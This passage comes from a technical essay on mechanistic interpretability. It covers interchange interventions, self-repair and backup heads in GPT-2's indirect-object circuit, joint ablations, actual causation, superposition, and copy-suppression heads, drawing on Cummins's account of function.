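and the network answers "no" only if $y$ is positive. That happens only when exactly one pair matches, where $y = 0.01$. The alignment assigns the first two hidden units to $B_1$ and the next two to $B_2$.

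The test is an interchange intervention, which patches the network and the algorithm in parallel. In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs. We run the network on the base input but give the units for $B_1$ the values they had on the source. Both $d_1$ and $d_2$ are then 1, $y$ is −1.98, and the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm also gives "yes" when $B_1$ is set to "different" and $B_2$ stays "different". The network and the algorithm therefore agree on a combination that neither input produces on its own.

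Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which network and algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[N_{b \leftarrow s} = H_{b \leftarrow s}\big].$$

Here $N_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the network's answer on base $b$ with one group of units set to its values on source $s$, and $H_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching change. If base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary agreement on answers. The example network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source for each variable, and the network's answer matches the algorithm's on all of them.

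A different system might store whether the first pair matches but compute its answer directly from all four inputs. It would always give the right answer, but changing the stored value would have no effect, whereas under the algorithm the answer should flip. Interchange interventions reveal this difference, which behavioural tests can't detect. Even this system passes if its activity is recoded in a complicated enough way, so the strictness of the standard depends on which alignments it allows. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the task, no grouping of individual neurons worked. An alignment did work after they rotated the layer's activations, which replaces single neurons with directions.

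The patching experiments on the S-inhibition heads allow a rough version of this test for IOI. The three-step algorithm has one crucial intermediate variable, the repeated name. If the S-inhibition heads carry it, patching in their activations from sentences that repeat "Mary" should reverse the model's preference. The average preference reversed only when the position of the first occurrence changed, whichever name was repeated. With that position as the variable, the algorithm predicts the correct sign of the average preference in all six sets of sentences. These averages don't give the algorithm's accuracy on single sentences, but they indicate that its second step should read "ignore the place where the repeated name first appeared" instead of "remove the repeated name".

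### What a matching algorithm adds to an explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose the principle "no computation without abstraction", under which a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after the system's variables are recoded. Following Woodward, they think a causal explanation should let people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. People can use an algorithm that passes the test to answer such questions in terms they understand, and to see where to intervene to change the result. The three find it hard to see what more anyone could demand of an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour.

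Researchers usually want more than that, because they observe only a small sample of behaviour and want to understand the rest. Suppose a child sorts pairs of shapes and faces correctly. If the child uses the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. If the child fails, whatever corresponded to $B_2$ registered at most whether two faces were the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that an explanation meant to predict new cases has to use variables that fit how the system works and learns, which not every successful alignment does.

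Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on IOI. If GPT-2 small rules out a name because it is repeated, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces the two people and the one in which John gives something away. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. In a control where the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

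The prediction was right, which counts in favour of the analysis. But the algorithm as stated has no name left to output in these sentences, and the model still preferred the correct name about 77% of the time, so something else must contribute to that success. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the ordinary sentences doesn't cover.

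### Checking each step

Interchange interventions compare final answers, so an algorithm could pass while misdescribing what happens along the way. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, make this criticism and propose four axioms instead. The researcher divides the network and the interpretation into the same number of steps, and supplies one function that translates activations into the interpretation's symbols and another that translates them back. Each axiom may fail on at most a proportion $\epsilon$ of inputs:

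- After each step, the translated activations match what the interpretation has computed from the start.
- Each step matches by itself, given the network's actual state before it.
- Replacing everything up to a given step with the interpretation leaves the network's output unchanged.
- Replacing any single step leaves the output unchanged.

The versions that run from the start are necessary because errors can accumulate. If ten steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs, at least one of them could be wrong on half of all inputs.

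Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies a logical formula. Each formula was a list of ten conditions, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$", that must all hold. In their interpretation, the first layer reads in the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer each respond to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and a high activation in any of these neurons makes the model output "yes".

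They tried two descriptions of those neurons. The simpler one lists the assignments that switch a neuron on, and the more complex one also includes assignments that make it less active. The simpler description got the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the complex one. But when the descriptions replaced the neurons, the simpler one changed the model's answer on only 0.3% of formulas and the complex one on 1.3%. Judging by the output alone would therefore have favored the description that was less accurate about the neurons.

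The axioms don't remove the researcher's choices either. The replacement worked this well only when Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to a value above the threshold for counting as active. When they didn't, the error rates rose to 13.5% and 24.9%. They also applied the axioms to an existing analysis of a modular addition network with continuous intermediate values. The match is perfect if two states count as the same whenever they have the same effect later on, but one step fails on essentially every input if the values have to agree to one decimal place.

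### Whether adequacy has a threshold

Trained models rarely satisfy exact causal abstraction, which allows no partial match, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define an approximate version. The researcher chooses a measure of how well two outcomes agree, a range of interventions to sample from, and a way to summarise the results, such as the average or the worst case. If the summary exceeds a cutoff $\eta$, the algorithm counts as an "$\eta$-approximate" abstraction. The theory doesn't specify $\eta$, just as Palumbo and colleagues' axioms don't specify $\epsilon$ and Wang and colleagues don't give a threshold for "small".

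Cummins treats the appropriateness of an analysis as a matter of degree, and a universal cutoff would be a mistake. Suppose one analysis of IOI is right on nine templates and always wrong on a tenth, while another is wrong on a random tenth of all sentences. If the templates are equally common, both score 90%. The first is fully adequate for a slightly narrower capacity, so its author only has to exclude the tenth template from the claim. The second can't be fixed this way because its errors are random. The purpose of the analysis matters too. Someone who plans to disable a behaviour by removing a circuit needs to know that nothing outside it can produce the behaviour, so they should look at the completeness score. Someone who wants to predict the model's answers on new sentences can tolerate a missing component more easily than a wrong step in the algorithm.

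A defect in the analysis also affects some of its function claims more than others. The failed completeness test suggests that Wang and colleagues left out or misjudged some interactions among the heads. The claim about head 9.9's copying would probably remain in an account of a better circuit, because separate evidence supports it. The claim that the S-inhibition heads remove the repeated name is weaker, because the patching results contradict it as worded, and making the circuit more faithful would not resolve that contradiction.

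## When redundancy and self-repair hide a component's contribution

If a researcher ablates head 9.9 and the model prefers "Mary" as strongly as before, the head may still have a function in the task. Concluding that it has none relies on a principle that Cummins criticised in the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who analysed functions as necessary conditions. On Nagel's account, saying that the function of chlorophyll is to enable photosynthesis means that plants cannot photosynthesise without it.

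Cummins uses his own kidneys to answer a possible defense of Nagel, that the artificial pump is an exception and a heart is still necessary in normal circumstances. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but he could normally do without it because the right one would suffice. The left kidney would become necessary only if the right one failed and he had no access to a kidney machine.

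Cummins argues that a single kidney has a function even when the body could do without it. Suppose the function belonged to the pair, and to a single kidney only when the body needed that one. If scientists had at first discovered only the left kidney, anything they said about its function would then have been false simply because there was a second kidney they hadn't found. The same argument applies to the brain, whose two hemispheres duplicate some mechanisms. Scientists know what some of these mechanisms do, even though they usually can't specify the conditions, if any exist, under which one of the duplicates becomes necessary. Those conditions would also be abnormal, and might differ from one person to the next.

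An ablation tests whether the model needs a component when the rest of the model is intact and can compensate. A researcher who concludes from a null result that the component has no function therefore repeats Nagel's mistake. But ablating a component that does nothing also gives a null result, so the researcher needs a way to tell such a component from one whose loss the rest of the model made up for.

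### GPT-2 small without its name movers

Wang and colleagues met this problem when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their path patching on the damaged model, they found that heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. They excluded heads that already belonged to another class and called the eight strongest of the rest "backup name movers".

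Four of the heads with this label resemble the name movers. Two others attended equally to both names before the knockout and copied both, and the remaining two attended mainly to "John". The knockout also changed the negative name movers, which suppressed the right name less strongly. One of them, head 10.7, began to promote it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the name-mover knockout on their own IOI sentences. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise had preserved the model's performance, they removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The drop of 0.28 in the plain ablation therefore greatly understates the name movers' original contribution.

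### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda measure the compensation for a head's loss as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Both are the ablated value minus the clean value, so a loss is negative. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it were 0.5, the ablation would have no effect at all, although the head contributed just as much to the intact model.

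The measure can also be negative for a head that was helping, which means that later components relied on the head and did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The measure is of little use for S-inhibition heads, because they have hardly any direct effect to restore.

McGrath and colleagues made the first large measurement of self-repair. They gave their 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, this did less damage than losing the layer's direct contribution alone should have done, even though it could also have disrupted later layers. For the middle layers, changes downstream restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of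 the variance in how the network changed.

Because removing a whole layer is a large change and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text, in several models. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually partial and varied a great deal. For the same head, the model might compensate for none of the lost contribution on one token and overcompensate on another, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

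Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that self-repair is usually partial. A circuit search only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial repair rarely changes which ones are identified as important. But they warn that repair can be complete on a narrow set of inputs. The IOI templates are such a set, and removing all three name movers causes only a 5% drop, which is close to complete repair.

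### Repair without a replacement

The word "self-repair" suggests that some other component does the missing work, but the same number can arise without any replacement. The simplest case is normalisation. Let $S$ be the number by which the model divides its final vector in the clean run, and $S'$ the corresponding number after the ablation. If nothing else responds, the new logit is the old one plus the change in direct effect, all multiplied by $S/S'$. The change is therefore

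$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

If a logit is 10, removing a head directly reduces it by 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Self-repair is therefore −0.31 + 0.5 = 0.19, which means normalisation offsets nearly two fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They had to cap extreme percentages to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

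The distortion is smaller when researchers track the logit difference. If that difference is 3.56 and the other numbers are unchanged, normalisation restores 0.02 × 3.06, or about 0.06. Normalisation also can't reverse the model's preference between two names, because dividing both logits by the same positive number leaves the higher one higher.

Erasure, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's output, can also register as self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula records the other 0.7 as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's work. At layer 23, McGrath and colleagues found that almost all the compensation was of this kind and came from MLPs.

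Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons at a time. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final layer's 11,008 neurons compensated for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ from text to text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so a researcher can't identify these neurons once and correct for them everywhere.

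McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how erasure and real repair can produce the same null result. An input $u$ sets a component to $x = u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

In the erasure version, $f = -x$. In the repair version, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. Ablating the component by setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output at 0 with erasure and at $u$ with repair, so the total effect of the ablation is zero in both.

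Under Cummins's definition, $x$ nevertheless has a function only in the repair version. That version has the capacity to pass its input on to the output, and $x$ does this until someone interferes. The erasure version lacks this capacity, so $x$ can't have a function relative to it. The researcher can tell the versions apart without knowing $f$ by checking whether the output depends on the input. Another test is to set $x$ to $u/2$, which leaves the output at 0 with erasure but raises it to $1.5u$ with repair.

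### Turning a component down gradually

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, apply partial interventions to real models. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of values instead of deleting them. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1, a neuron has its normal value for the statement. At −1, it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between the two.

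At each dose, they measured how much other units later in the network contributed to the verdict. If a unit were a reserve that switched on when the core failed, its contribution should stay flat at first and then jump. Instead, the contributions changed gradually, and a straight line described most of them well:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. For example, one neuron in the Gemma model contributed roughly −0.33 − 0.73λ on true statements. It lowered the model's lead for the right verdict by 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 0.33 with the core neurons at the halfway point (λ = 0). If an ablation brought the core to that point, the 0.73 difference would count as repair by this neuron, even though it was still pushing the model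 towards the wrong answer.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an existing opposition. Their evidence against sudden switching is good, but it doesn't establish that the response is linear in the dose. The doses they held out for testing lay between doses used for fitting, and a curve predicted the responses better than a straight line did. They also report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, which came from removing the output of whole heads. Ahmad and colleagues moved neurons between naturally occurring values, which need not shrink the final vector much.

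Their account is less convincing for the IOI backup heads. They exchanged the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between sentences with the two names swapped, and tested ten later heads. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, but only head 10.7 had a steep slope, at −0.89. None of the others was steeper than −0.13. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, head 9.0 could not be tested because it is in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response, and head 10.10 had a slope of only −0.02.

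The design may explain this, because exchanging the outputs changes *which* name the name movers write, and even at the halfway point they still write some of both. A head that steps in only when no other head has written a name would not respond. The experiment therefore leaves open whether Wang and colleagues' knockout released an existing opposition in these heads or made them do something new.

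### Repair in small and large models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measure how much each mechanism contributes to repair. They zeroed attention heads that retrieve the right name in IOI sentences. They calculated repair as the heads' lost direct contribution minus the fall in the logit difference, then divided it by source. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing ten such heads produced 0.97 of repair. Weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32, the net change in all the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the small remainder.

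They then compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they removed heads with a combined direct contribution of roughly 0.8. They repeated the ablation with the backup heads frozen at their original outputs, and again with the suppressing heads frozen as well. The table gives the results for four of the models. A negative number means the model's lead for the right name grew.

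| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, removing heads that were helping slightly improved performance. A researcher who relied on the ablation alone would have called them useless or harmful. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. If this pattern holds in other models and tasks, a null result is least trustworthy in small models, and GPT-2 small is smaller than any of these. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second family of models, but only on IOI sentences.

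Larger models still have backup heads, though they may be harder to find. Gupta and colleagues needed one head to cover 90% of the heads' helpful response in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 34 in the largest. Freezing those 34 increased the damage by 0.30, although the heads' responses had added up to a net gain of only 0.07, possibly because helpful and harmful changes in different heads largely cancelled out. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.

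The last column of the table also shows that freezing recovers a hidden contribution imperfectly. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the fall with everything frozen was twice the removed heads' direct contribution. Components after the frozen heads still respond to both the ablation and the freezing.

### Whether a backup head has its function in advance

The kidney argument is enough to show that the name movers have a function. Head 9.9 copies "Mary" in the intact model, and that is still its function even though other heads would do the copying if it were ablated. The backup heads are a harder case because, like a spare tyre, they do little on IOI sentences until the name movers are ablated, whereas Cummins's left kidney filters blood every day.

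The backup heads seem to meet Cummins's first condition, since they can already move names before any component is removed. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes do so in the intact model on more varied text. When the researchers fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads also started to move names.

Whether an adequate analysis would cite this capacity depends on what the analysis is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain the intact model's preference for "Mary" on IOI sentences, it should cite what each head actually contributes. As a group, the eight backup heads directly contribute 0.57 in a model whose lead is 2.57, so calling the group "dormant" is an exaggeration. This analysis should therefore give their name moving a minor part and leave out their ability to take over.

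A different target is the model's ability to keep preferring "Mary" after losing the name movers. Any analysis of this ability must include the backup heads' takeover. The undamaged model really has this capacity, since a disposition can exist without being triggered, though nothing triggers it in ordinary use. Why training would produce it is a separate question. A third target is predicting names in text generally, and for that task the backup heads are simply name movers that contribute little on IOI sentences.

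Wang and colleagues' completeness test compares the circuit with the model after knockouts, on the view that a circuit should also explain how the model performs when damaged. That is a reason to include eight heads in the 26-head circuit that the 13-head circuit leaves out. Someone who only wants to explain the intact model's answers could reasonably prefer the 13-head circuit.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that acts in the intact network or the parts that compensate when that layer is ablated. On Cummins's account, one can answer only after specifying which capacity is being explained. A researcher who writes "head 10.10 is a backup name mover" should therefore add what it backs up and under what damage, because the label is true only for some targets.

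### Ablating components together

If two components can each do a job, removing both should reveal what removing either one hides. Let $\mathrm{TE}(a)$ be the total effect of ablating component $a$ and $\mathrm{TE}(a,b)$ the effect of ablating $a$ and $b$ together. The quantity

$$\mathrm{TE}(a,b) - \mathrm{TE}(a) - \mathrm{TE}(b)$$

is zero if the effects simply add up, and positive if each component covers for the other. For two kidneys it is large, because losing either does little harm and losing both is fatal. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers together with the backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

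Ablating every combination of heads is impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues' method starts from a set of heads that the researcher already considers important. It ablates each remaining head twice, once with that set present and once with it removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect on the output grows with the set removed. A head with the same effect in both conditions gets a low score, even if that effect is large.

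Gong and colleagues prove that some comparison of this kind is unavoidable. A perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, judged by its activation, by the output's sensitivity to small changes in it, and by the effect of ablating it. A small example shows how. Let a main component $p$ and a backup $b$ both equal 1, and let the output be

$$y = p + (1 - p)\,b.$$

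When $p$ is 1, the term with $b$ is zero, so changing $b$ has no more effect than changing a component that isn't connected to the output. Setting $p$ to 0 makes the output equal to $b$. The proof doesn't cover every kind of evidence, since examining a head's matrix or observing the head on other text can reveal a capacity it isn't using on the task.

On IOI, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method restricted to the intact model. The result depended on removing the name movers specifically. When Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage when removed, the figure dropped to 40%. Normalisation doesn't explain the result, since the ranking improved when they held the divisors at their original values.

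This test is easier than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and seeing which heads became influential. The method does nearly the same thing, so it should find nearly the same heads. Across twelve further tests on IOI and on repeated sequences, the method's scores correlated positively with how much repair each head did in all but one, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

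The method also requires knowing what to remove, so a researcher who has missed the main component can't use it to look for the backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more open-ended check for circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things. The researchers deleted the circuit they had found in each of four models, then ran the same search on what was left. They found no strong compact replacement. They note that this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many more connections, or one that only a different dataset or measure would reveal.

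Hu and colleagues describe a neuroscience experiment in which comparing single and joint interventions is more informative. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might do so redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Hu and colleagues read this as evidence for two partly redundant modules, either of which can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

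The researchers could draw this conclusion because they recorded the activity itself. If they had recorded only whether the mouse moved correctly, silencing one side might have appeared to have no effect. Interpretability researchers can likewise record what the remaining heads write, as well as the final logits. But the mouse experiment had two obvious candidates, one on each side of the brain, whereas in a transformer it isn't obvious which heads to pair. The mouse result also doesn't show what the preparatory activity contributes to the movement.

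### Actual causes and frozen backups

Philosophers of causation have long worried about similar cases, asking how something can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. They distinguish two patterns in which either of two causes would have been enough. In overdetermination both causes act, while in preemption one acts and prevents the other from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example of a man, Jim, who is both stabbed and poisoned. If the knife kills Jim before the poison can work, the stabbing caused his death, even though he would have died without it.

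*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies backup heads as preemption and argues that ablation systematically misses redundant causes. An ordinary ablation search would find the component that acts, but would find its backup only after removing that component. The IOI case fits this pattern less neatly. Removing the name movers caused only a 5% drop, so a search with a high threshold could miss them too, and the backup heads contribute something even when nothing has been ablated.

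McGrath and colleagues suggest using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation to assign responsibility in such cases. Roughly, in Halpern's later version, something caused an outcome if changing it would have changed the outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were. When Jim died, the poison had not killed him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the stabbing, Jim survives, so the stabbing counts as a cause. The poisoning doesn't, because no choice of actual facts to hold fixed makes his death depend on it.

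Freezing the backup heads applies this recipe to a network. These heads wrote little in the actual run, so the researcher holds their outputs at that level while removing the name movers. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, this lowered the logit difference by 0.28 + 0.57 = 0.85, so the name movers caused about a third of the model's original 2.57 lead for the right name. The average lead was still positive, however, so the experiment doesn't show that they caused the model to prefer "Mary" in the first place. Whether the name movers count as a cause therefore depends on which outcome one chooses, just as function claims do.

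If two heads both write "Mary" and either would be enough, the outcome is overdetermined, and removing one head while holding the other at its actual output doesn't change it. Halpern's definition counts the pair as the cause and each head as only a part of it. The philosopher Sander Beckers has proposed a definition that fits the kidney example better: a cause is a necessary member of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The left kidney and its blood supply belong to such a set, which doesn't have to include the right kidney.

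The theory remains in dispute. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that the Halpern–Pearl approach fails to distinguish preemption from overdetermination correctly in at least one example. The practical difficulty of choosing which components to freeze matters more for interpretability, because freezing the wrong ones can hide the contribution the researcher is looking for. For example, an S-inhibition head will seem to do almost nothing if the researcher ablates it while holding the name movers at their original outputs.

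The researcher therefore needs to know which downstream changes are compensation and which carry the component's normal effect. The definition of actual causation doesn't distinguish them, so the researcher has to rely on a hypothesis about what the component does. Even a correct verdict would apply only to one output on one sentence. It could establish that head 9.9 helped cause the model's answer, but not that it did so by copying "Mary".

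## When one component does different things on different inputs

Almost all the evidence about head 9.9 comes from sentences built on 15 templates. GPT-2 small also continues news stories, recipes and computer code, and head 9.9 runs on that text too. Readers who see it called a "name mover" will probably take this as a description of the head in general. That description is accurate only if the head does much the same thing on other text, and some components do different things on different inputs.

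### More features than neurons

The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains superposition for lay readers.

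Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each of six features switches on a different pair of them.

| Feature | Activity of neurons 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Chair | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Bread | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| River | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Violin | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Tax | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

A later layer can detect the feature that uses neurons $i$ and $j$ by computing $\max(0,\, n_i + n_j - 1)$, where $n_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$. On a text about a cat, the cat detector gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and every other detector gives 0. This includes the chair detector, even though the directions for "cat" and "chair" overlap at neuron 1.

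Features that occur together interfere with each other. If a text mentions both a cat and a tax, all four neurons are on and all six detectors give 1. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If they are rare enough, the network can represent far more features than it has neurons. According to *What are polysemantic neurons*, $n$ neurons can hold roughly $e^{Cn}$ features in this way, where $C$ depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate. With one feature per neuron, they could hold only $n$.

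Suppose a researcher zeroes neuron 1. The detectors for "cat", "chair" and "bread" then give 0 on every single-feature text, while the other three work as before. If the test sentences are all about cats, the researcher sees only the loss of cat detection and may call neuron 1 a cat neuron. If the sentences are mixed, the researcher measures an average of different effects. For example, the ablation might lower the right answer's lead by 4 on cat sentences and by 2 on chair sentences, but raise it by 3 on bread sentences. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is a drop of 1, which doesn't match the effect on any of the three kinds of sentence.

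Neuron 1 acts the same way in all three cases, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream. The cases differ in which other neuron is on, and this changes what later layers do with the sum. In Craver's terms, the neuron has one isolated description and three contextual ones.

Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* says people often blur the two. Two neurons might represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "chair" as (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the two features' directions are perpendicular, so a researcher could rotate the axes to get one unit per feature. In superposition, such as six features in four dimensions, no rotation can do this. In either case, ablating a single polysemantic neuron damages more than one feature.

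### Heads with more than one job

Attention heads can be just as hard to label. When token A is followed by B and later appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B. Wang and colleagues confirmed on repeated sequences of random tokens that the two induction heads in their IOI circuit do this. In an IOI sentence, A is "John" and B is "went", so induction would raise the logit of "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help the model predict "Mary". The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the output encodes this position.

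The logit difference after the final "to" reflects the position signal but not any boost to "went" earlier in the sentence. A researcher who measured the prediction right after a repeated token might see only the copying. Either measurement would give good evidence for one function without revealing the other.

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) give a clearer case in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. They studied how a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs completes docstrings, the comments that describe a Python function's arguments line by line. Suppose a function's definition lists the names A, B and C among others, and the docstring has already described A and B. After the next "param", the model should write C.

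Head 1.4 contributes at two positions. At the comma after B in the definition, it attends to B and passes on which name has just occurred. Another head then carries this information to C. At the last "param" in the docstring, head 1.4 attends to B again, this time because B followed an earlier "param", as an induction head would. Two heads in the last layer use both pieces of information to find C and copy it.

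Heimersheim and Janiak could separate these functions because they patched each position individually and used several source prompts. Head 1.4 mattered at the comma when the source prompt had different names in the definition, and at "param" when it had different names in the docstring. Zeroing the head everywhere would have combined both effects into a single drop in performance.

They then tested what makes the head switch, using short sequences in which the same token appears before and after three unrelated words. If that token was "param", the head attended from its second occurrence to the word after the first, like an induction head. If it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With ordinary words such as "lemon" it attended only to the start of the text, which they interpret as being inactive. Even the current token doesn't settle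 the matter, though. When an equals sign replaced the last of the three words, the head treated the comma as it had treated "param". (They suspect that this helps with arguments that have default values, such as "size=None".)

This analysis is incomplete, since the eight heads in the proposed circuit predicted the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the whole model and 17% by chance. The head's two attention patterns were still observed directly. Heimersheim and Janiak had not worked out how the head produces them, so it is unclear whether they are two mechanisms or one with a complicated trigger.

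A head may also serve two stages of the same task. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) intervened on GPT-2 Large as it answered 100 two-step questions, such as who leads a certain man's country of citizenship. Some heads mainly affected the intermediate answer (the country) and others mainly the final one, but many affected both. Those effects don't show whether such a head does two jobs or one job that both answers need.

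### One role behind several labels

A component that behaves differently on different inputs may not have several separate functions. In the IOI task, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a negative name mover, which makes the correct name less likely. On repeated random sequences it behaves as an "anti-induction" head, making the token that followed the current one last time less likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that it scored highest of all the model's heads on both behaviours, and that a single description covers most of what it does on ordinary text.

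Attention head 10.7 performs a role called copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it already appears in the text. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head does this when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.

To test the manifestation, McDougall and colleagues calculated from the head's matrix what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. To test the trigger, they calculated which token the head would attend to most when the model was predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. Because these calculations use simplified inputs, the researchers also sampled predictions on real text,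 drawing from the 5% on which the head had the most effect. About 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour the description covers, they designed an ablation that removes everything else. At each position it keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly there, and replaces the rest with averages. From what remains, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token itself. They then compared this with an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

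$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{preserving}}}{D_{\text{mean}}},$$

where $D$ measures how far an ablation moves the model's probabilities from their original values, averaged over a large sample of web text. The result was 76.9%, so the special ablation did less than a quarter of the damage of removing the head.

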